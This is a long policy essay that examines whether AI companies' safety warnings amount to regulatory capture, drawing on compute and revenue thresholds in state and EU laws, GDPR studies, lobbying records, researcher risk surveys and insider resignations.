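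For some readers the agreement made things look worse. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, found the timing suspicious because the resignation, an Anthropic report on criminal misuse of its models and the essay all came within days of each other. He wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and "it is called 'existential risk.'" But the timing alone doesn't settle much, since the same sequence would be expected if people at the company had become frightened over the summer. Amodei explained that he hadn't called for a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. Studying them, in his view, would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The dates fit equally well with Karpf's point that Anthropic had taken the lead in the meantime.

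Sacks had an answer by the next day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down if they want to. He said they should stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability, the rules that make a manufacturer pay when its product injures someone. This is a good debating point, but a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, and agreements between competitors to hold back are the kind that antitrust law restricts. Still, the argument puts the companies in an awkward position, because asking for permission to coordinate looks very much like asking for permission to collude.

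On Monday 14 September Donald Trump went further and denied the danger. He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over. Most of Trump's voters were less sure, judging by the Public First poll taken that week.

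Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Stigler would have said that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it. So would Trump's adviser Sacks, who argues that the rules would enrich the big companies. Trump and Sacks both attacked the warnings that week, but they had opposite theories of what the companies would gain from them.

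They shared the idea that somebody had manufactured the alarm. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Sacks had been blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts had also suggested that the latest warnings were a "psyop" (a campaign of psychological manipulation) connected with the coming elections and with competition from open models. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks hinted Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". These are forms of the elite network claim and are much harder to check than a complaint about a bill.

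### From motives to numbers

VandeHei and Allen recount that the AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. Fifteen days earlier, the president had called the danger a hoax. Amodei later said that the accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside the companies. The accord didn't satisfy the critics who wanted binding rules or stop the accusations from the right. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued on 2 October that Anthropic could not afford to lose its share of an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept accelerating.

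Over the next two months Sacks's version became more specific. On 17 October he attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written, but conceded that "some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold, which counted a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because he expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

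Sacks renewed the charge of regulatory capture on 30 November, when the companies made their second round of appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs that day, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In an interview the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". This time Sacks explained the mechanism, arguing that compliance is a fixed cost that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models can't. He put today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Safety advocates answer that smaller models are dangerous too, especially downloadable ones whose safeguards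 a user can remove.

In a little over a year, the leading accuser had moved from a claim about Anthropic's motives to a claim about where to draw a line. This was some progress, because people can check the second claim without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. His proposals still met a "chilly" reception outside his own company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

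Much of this coverage goes back to David Sacks's social media account. In 2025, Bloomberg made two sentences from Sacks into a news bulletin. The conservative site Townhall ran a headline about a September post, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), and 24/7 Wall St. put his October post on its homepage when the post had 133 likes. Counting headlines that contain "regulatory capture" would therefore exaggerate how many people had reached that conclusion independently.

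### Does it matter that such different people agree?

Gebru, Andreessen, Sacks and Karpf all distrust the companies, but they reason mostly from the same public fact, that companies which profit from AI are asking for rules about AI. Their agreement is therefore not four independent pieces of evidence for the accusation.

They also part ways as soon as they say what the trick is. For Andreessen the rules would be too heavy for small firms to bear, while Karpf fears that rules shaped by the industry will have no force behind them. He compares Amodei's evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. (There is one odd point of contact. Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, on using existing law to hold them liable for harm.)

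Ethics scholars were making a version of the charge two and a half years before Sacks attacked Clark, so it can't be dismissed as just a Republican talking point or an investor's excuse.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he has a company to protect has to consider his critics' interests too, since several of them had a good deal at stake when they spoke.

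| Accuser | Position at the time | What they might lose if the warnings prevailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gebru | Founder of a research institute that depends on grants | Money and attention for work on present harms |
| Andreessen | Co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; member of Meta's board | Value of AI startups; Meta's freedom to release open models |
| Ng | Head of AI Fund, which starts AI companies | Cheap open models for those companies to build on |
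| LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Freedom to publish Meta's open models |
| Sacks | Technology investor and government adviser | Value of startups that would have to comply |
| Huang | Head of Nvidia | Chip sales, if companies built fewer data centers |

Sacks is the most open to a charge of self-interest, because he also helped to make policy. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while advising the president on the subject. Sacks denied a conflict of interest. 404 Media accepted that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with him about Anthropic, but said the argument would be "far more compelling" from someone else. It said Sacks and Musk had found a better way to bend regulation toward their own investments by working directly for the president.

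Andreessen's financial interests are more mixed than the table suggests. His firm reportedly owned shares in OpenAI as well, so he might have profited from the cartel he warned about. In his essay he wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. By the same standard, an investor whose fund grows when AI companies grow is probably acting out of self-interest when he plays down the risks.

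These interests don't prove the accusers wrong, any more than Amodei's shareholding proves him wrong. But Sacks's accusation of "capture" is weak evidence on its own, since he would probably make it against almost any rule that cost startups money. His figure of 10²⁵, however, is right or wrong regardless of what he owns. Self-interest also can't explain the accusation as a whole. Karpf, an academic, and Noah, a journalist, have no obvious stake in cheap open models, and both want the government to regulate AI companies more firmly than Sacks does.

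## Would strict safety rules favour the largest AI companies?

Strict safety rules would favour the largest AI companies if every developer had to follow them. Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. But the advantage is much smaller when the rules apply only to companies with high revenue, as they do in California and in Anthropic's published proposals, so most of the argument is about who has to comply.

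Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, roughly enough to employ fifteen or twenty specialists. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue would spend less than 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 50 percent. The larger company is about the size of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Kahn put at $65 billion in August.

If the rules exempt every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company's cost falls to zero. A company just above the line pays 1 percent of its revenue, which is still about 120 times the giant's share. The threshold moves the disadvantage from startups to mid-sized challengers and makes it much smaller. Some firms might limit their growth to stay under the line. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that French firms cluster at 49 employees because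 many labour rules begin at 50. But an AI company that doubles its sales every year probably won't turn customers away to save 1 percent of its revenue.

The $5 million figure is only an illustration, and the newest proposals could cost far more. At $50 million, the company just above the threshold would pay 10 percent, and the threshold would have to rise to $5 billion to bring that back down to 1 percent. Stricter rules therefore need a higher threshold to protect challengers.

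### What the companies are asking for

Amodei's November plan is the most detailed of the recent appeals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describe its five parts:

- a risk assessment each time a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, with disclosure of serious incidents
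- mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations they license, and government power to block a release or an internal training run
- embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to build later ones, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days
- capability thresholds that a company may not cross until its safety and security have kept up

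OpenAI's memo from the same day resembles the last item, since it would require laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first three items mostly require staff and money, so the arithmetic above applies to them. How strict they would be is a separate question. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's earlier, voluntary version of embedded evaluators lacked the serious government penalties that back bank supervisors, on whom the idea was modelled. Without penalties, the evaluators would not burden startups or restrain the largest companies.

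The effect of a waiting period on competition depends on which models it covers. Suppose company A finishes a model 60 days before company B finishes an equally good one, and the law sets a 90-day wait. If the wait applies to both models, A can use its model for research on day 90 and B on day 150, so A keeps its lead. If the wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, B is exempt and can start on day 60, a month before A. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and it covers only models that advance the frontier. Amodei's proposal for the law refers to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which could mean either rule.

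### Where the thresholds lie

Amodei has long answered the fixed-cost objection by saying that his proposals spare smaller rivals, and the legal affairs site Lawfare notes how often he repeats this. The published texts mostly support him. A framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June applies only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a financial one. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets similar thresholds. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment signed in March replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

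| Rule | Operations used in training | Money test for the main duties | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | More than 10²⁵ | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
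| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Proposal |

The European rule is the closest to what Sacks fears. A startup that trains a model above 10²⁵ operations has the same testing, incident-reporting and security duties as Google. That threshold is no longer very high. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Nvidia's H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips do the work for less. A startup with one good funding round could afford that, but reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much.

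Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ figure is therefore reasonable against a law with no money test. It is much weaker against the June framework, which would cover a startup only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. If Congress kept Anthropic's computing figure but dropped the money test, the United States would have a law similar to Europe's.

He also worries that a business that builds dozens of small custom models would have to pay for compliance on each. California largely avoids this by defining a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that adapts someone else's giant model with a little extra training therefore doesn't become one. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than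 about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

California still places some requirements on small frontier developers. They must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These requirements are trivial for a company that has just spent $100 million or more on training.

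Of the present rules, the flat fines in American laws most clearly favour the largest companies because, like fixed costs, they take a smaller share of a bigger company's revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is under 0.002 percent of revenue for a company earning $60 billion. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's amendment cut the state's maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European maximum for providers of these models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe $1.8 billion. Anthropic's framework would also make penalties rise with revenue.

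If the dangers are real, exempting small firms reduces safety. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic also writes in its framework that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would cover smaller firms. Today's exemptions can therefore answer Sacks only as long as smaller firms' models are less dangerous.

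### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on rules with almost no exemptions for small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It exempted firms with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but otherwise gave small and large firms much the same duties.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. The capture claim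 predicts this pattern. However, the overall rise had faded by the end of 2018, though concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger effects in a second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. The loss of existing apps is less serious than it sounds, because an abandoned app with a dozen users counts as one exit. The fall in new apps matters more, since a few of the missing ones might have become popular. They also estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, but this is less certain than the counts because it comes from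 an economic model of what would have happened without the law.

Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found in 2022 that companies exposed to the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, lost about 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology firms were hurt most, while the largest technology companies showed no clear loss.

These results support Sacks's argument about rules that cover everyone, but they are weaker evidence about rules for a handful of frontier developers. The GDPR also restricted tracking, which was how many small advertising firms made their money, while an AI testing rule doesn't restrict how developers make theirs. A threshold that exempts smaller developers might still not prevent customers from favouring large ones. Websites may have kept Google because a famous supplier seemed legally safer. A bank could similarly prefer an AI model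 that licensed testers had examined to a startup's model that the law exempted from testing.

### What the companies have lobbied for

Most large AI companies have pushed against costly rules, when they should have pushed for them if they wanted a barrier against rivals. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, accepts that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

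The first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences. Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed it. Anthropic at first asked for a narrower bill that gave the state less power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

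The record in Europe is similar. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Mistral, a small French startup, also campaigned later that year against binding rules for such models, which fits Sacks's view that such rules would hurt small firms.

In California in 2025, Anthropic backed SB 53, while two industry groups opposed the bill and three more opposed it unless amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators had by then narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100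 million to $500 million. The committee had added the $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The increase is harder to explain as protection for startups, because a developer with $400 million in revenue isn't a small startup.

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last of those amendments, so the bill it endorsed placed little burden on the company. According to the bill's findings, the major developers already published the kind of safety frameworks it requires.

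The companies have also fought over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, and the *Financial Times* reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic's June framework would allow a federal law to override state rules only if it was at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only on the same narrow subjects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that position.

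Campaign money was split along the same lines. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $25 million together with his wife. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action (not the London polling firm), which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures date from nine months before the vote, so the final totals were probably higher. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. But after helping to fund the campaign against Bores, he signed OpenAI's November plea for limits on superintelligence, which would be much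 stricter than the RAISE Act.

### What insiders expected

In January and February 2024, before either state law existed, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in government, research and civil society. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three brought up the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One thought AI companies had no reason to seek protection from competitors because they weren't yet making money from their products, which is no longer a good argument. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with "billion-dollar training runs". That argument still has force, since our figure of $5 million is only 0.5 percent of the cost of such a run.

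The experts thought industry's power came mainly from its influence over what officials hear. Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Agenda-setting means steering which problems officials think about, and the experts mostly described companies using it against regulation. Wei and colleagues add that firms that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Still, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy.

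None of these experts worked for a company that builds general-purpose models, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience, so the counts don't measure opinion across the field. Birhane and colleagues reached a compatible result from news coverage. In 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, they identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. They were looking for capture, and news stories over-represent what journalists find scandalous, but companies that wanted heavy rules would be unlikely to complain about red tape.

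Anthropic is the exception. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to adopt what it already does, since this costs it little and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". SB 53 fits this description well, and so do embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already begun to use. But the rivals that would have to catch up are companies such as Meta, not startups below the threshold. A 60- to 90-day wait would also be much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days.

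### Licences, cartels and open models

Licensing threatens competition more than reporting duties do because a developer has to wait for permission. A startup with $40 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would use up $20 million during a four-month wait for approval, four times the yearly compliance bill in the earlier example. A giant could keep selling its existing models while it waited. A revenue threshold protects the startup only until it becomes a serious competitor. Licensing officials also need technical advice, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the people best placed to advise them work for the dominant firms.

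Anthropic's framework would license the evaluators instead of the developers. An agency could block a model only for listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and developers could go to court. This is better than open-ended permission. But Amodei's November version makes testing compulsory, and Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. If only a few evaluators qualify, companies that already work with them will probably be tested first. A legal deadline for each test would help challengers, but it might also let a dangerous model through before anyone had finished examining it.

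An exemption from antitrust law, which Sacks thinks would create a cartel, is harder still to defend. Companies can share news of a security flaw without harming customers, but if they agreed to delay new models, each would save on training and face less pressure to cut prices, whether or not the danger was real. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would at least let others catch up, but a private agreement wouldn't guarantee that. Companies have a safer route, because US law lets competitors jointly petition Congress to set the pace by legislation, so they don't need to agree on it among themselves.

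Size thresholds help least with open models. A rule that required developers to withdraw or monitor downloaded copies would in effect ban open release at any size. Even if the law exempted every startup, those that build on free models would lose them and have to buy from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei told his critics in August that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". His company's framework would, in extreme cases, let an agency restrict access to models already in use. That is simple for a model that runs on its developer's computers but close to impossible for one that has been downloaded.

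Open-ended licensing, private agreements on pace, and duties that only closed models can meet are the rules most likely to entrench incumbents, along with Europe's threshold if computing keeps getting cheaper. Disclosure and testing rules that apply only to companies above a high revenue line would do startups little direct harm. Anthropic's published proposals are mostly of this second kind, so they would give it little protection from small firms. They could do more to preserve the ranking among the few leading companies, especially if a waiting period applies equally to the leader and to those trying to catch up.

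## Are those who warn doing so for gain?

Most people who warn about AI seem to believe what they say, and several gave up a job or risked a fortune to say it. Self-interest is a poor explanation for their fear. It better explains why AI companies respond to that fear by continuing to build and asking for rules they can accept.

Alexander argued on 15 October 2026 that the people warning about AI are sincere. He considers many debates about AI hard to resolve, but he calls the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He says that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the people inside them, that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

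### Are independent researchers as worried?

Alexander relies on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a lasting and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has run versions of this survey since 2016.

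The question covers more than extinction. A researcher who expects people to live on in comfort, but with machines permanently in charge, could answer 90 percent. In the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was phrased (Grace and Korzekwa, 2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the plainest version, so a minority with very high answers pulled up the average.

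A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) also objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. About 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which describes the other rounds as very similar.

This could matter a lot, but only a large bias would erase the result. Suppose that half of the respondents were worried, and that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest. If *p* is the true share of worried researchers, equal numbers of worried and unworried replies mean that

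2*p* = 1 − *p*

and *p* is a third. If the worried were three times as likely to respond, *p* would be a quarter.

AI Impacts has evidence that the bias was smaller than this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else, so safety enthusiasts didn't produce that figure. But this defence also weakens the figure as expert testimony, because it relies on answers from people who had barely thought about the subject.

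Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He declined to take the 2023 survey and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. He also disliked questions that required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, one of the pause letter's critics, pointed out that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI ethics.

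Researchers seemed much calmer in a competing survey from the same year. University College London (UCL) polled 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024, and 54 percent said AI has more benefits than risks, while 9 percent said the reverse, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Asked what worried them most, only 3 percent named the existential threat, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* More of them named malicious use (11 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of just 4 percent.

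Both surveys can be right. A person may see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in some later decade and still worry more about fraud this year. But the typical AI researcher is less frightened than Hinton.

Testing Alexander's phrase "just as concerned" also requires a comparison with people inside the companies, and the evidence on that is mixed. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

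Newer surveys suggest that concern is now widespread. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with $100 billion in losses enough to count as a catastrophe. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power, which is close to what critics of the companies fear.

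Alexander therefore overstates how alike insiders and outsiders are. But many researchers with no product to sell take the danger seriously, which is hard to explain if the companies made it up.

### People who paid to speak

Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than ticking a box in a survey, which requires no sacrifice. An insincere person would rarely be willing to give up a job. But the best-known dissenters made very different sacrifices.

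Hinton, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, left Google at 75. He said he wanted to speak freely and was getting too old for technical work, so he probably didn't give up much by leaving. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is a fair description of Bengio, but Hinton had spent ten years at Google.

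Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. He kept the shares because OpenAI backed down after journalists exposed its exit agreements, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). If he had only wanted an audience, he could have waited until they vested in November. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

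Coxon's resignation is good evidence of what he believes and weaker evidence of the danger. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead there. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. He could speak about his colleagues from firsthand experience. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear. If so, the public warnings are milder than what these people think.

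Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Employees who resign get much more attention than the many who work with the same models and stay, but many of those who stay are worried too. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Signing probably did employees little harm, since senior executives had signed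 too.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop, which would presumably hurt the value of their own shares. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Calls to stop training are harder to explain as boasting than claims that a model is too dangerous to release.

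### Warnings from before the companies

Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence years before he had a company. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from 27 October 2013 between Amodei, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei didn't work in tech. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the growing number of AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

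This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to benefit Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. He also wanted a coordinated approach before the company existed. The story is no defense of Brockman, who signed OpenAI's call for limits nine years later.

Altman's record is more ambiguous, because his warning and his business plan came at almost the same time. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

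Early warnings also can't explain the details of present demands, such as why a threshold should sit at 10²⁵ operations or why a waiting period should last 60 to 90 days and not a year. Amodei could have honestly held the same fear since 2013 and still prefer the draft that suits his firm.

### Would the plot pay?

The warnings look like a mistake if the companies hope to gain lighter treatment from government. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. There is no evidence that Anthropic's warnings caused the order, but a company that keeps telling officials its products are dangerous makes such orders easier to justify. The institute's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the first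 release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

If the companies want a government-run slowdown that freezes their lead, the Trump administration is unlikely to give them one. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself because it expects China to press on. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could also make a slowdown unlikely.

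But companies sometimes pursue foolish plans, and some gains don't require a new law. A reputation for caution could help Anthropic recruit researchers, reassure business customers or look trustworthy before a stock market listing. Alexander's argument works well against the idea of a grand plot, but it doesn't rule out ordinary opportunism by people who also believe their warnings.

### Sincere people with something to gain

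The best case against Alexander holds even if the warners are sincere. People who think powerful AI is near and dangerous are more likely to join a company that says so. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has attracted like-minded people since. Its staff's fear is therefore partly a result of recruitment, so a thousand worried employees are much weaker evidence of danger than a thousand worried researchers picked at random would be.

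Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on existential risk answered almost the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers', according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Small differences in wording and the more than two years between the surveys probably account for some of that gap.

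Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone needs a very good reason to build it. The usual reason is that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. This argument supports the most lucrative course of action, though it might still be correct. But Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" inside Anthropic, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Building something one fears can look monstrous to an outsider. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated an estimate by Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, as a threat.

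Personal interests may also have kept people who believe AI is dangerous from criticising AI companies. *What just happened?*, a critique from inside the alignment community (the researchers trying to make AI do what people intend), complains that the community hardly criticised the companies until recently. Its members could have kept quiet to protect their jobs, friendships or influence without lying about the danger.

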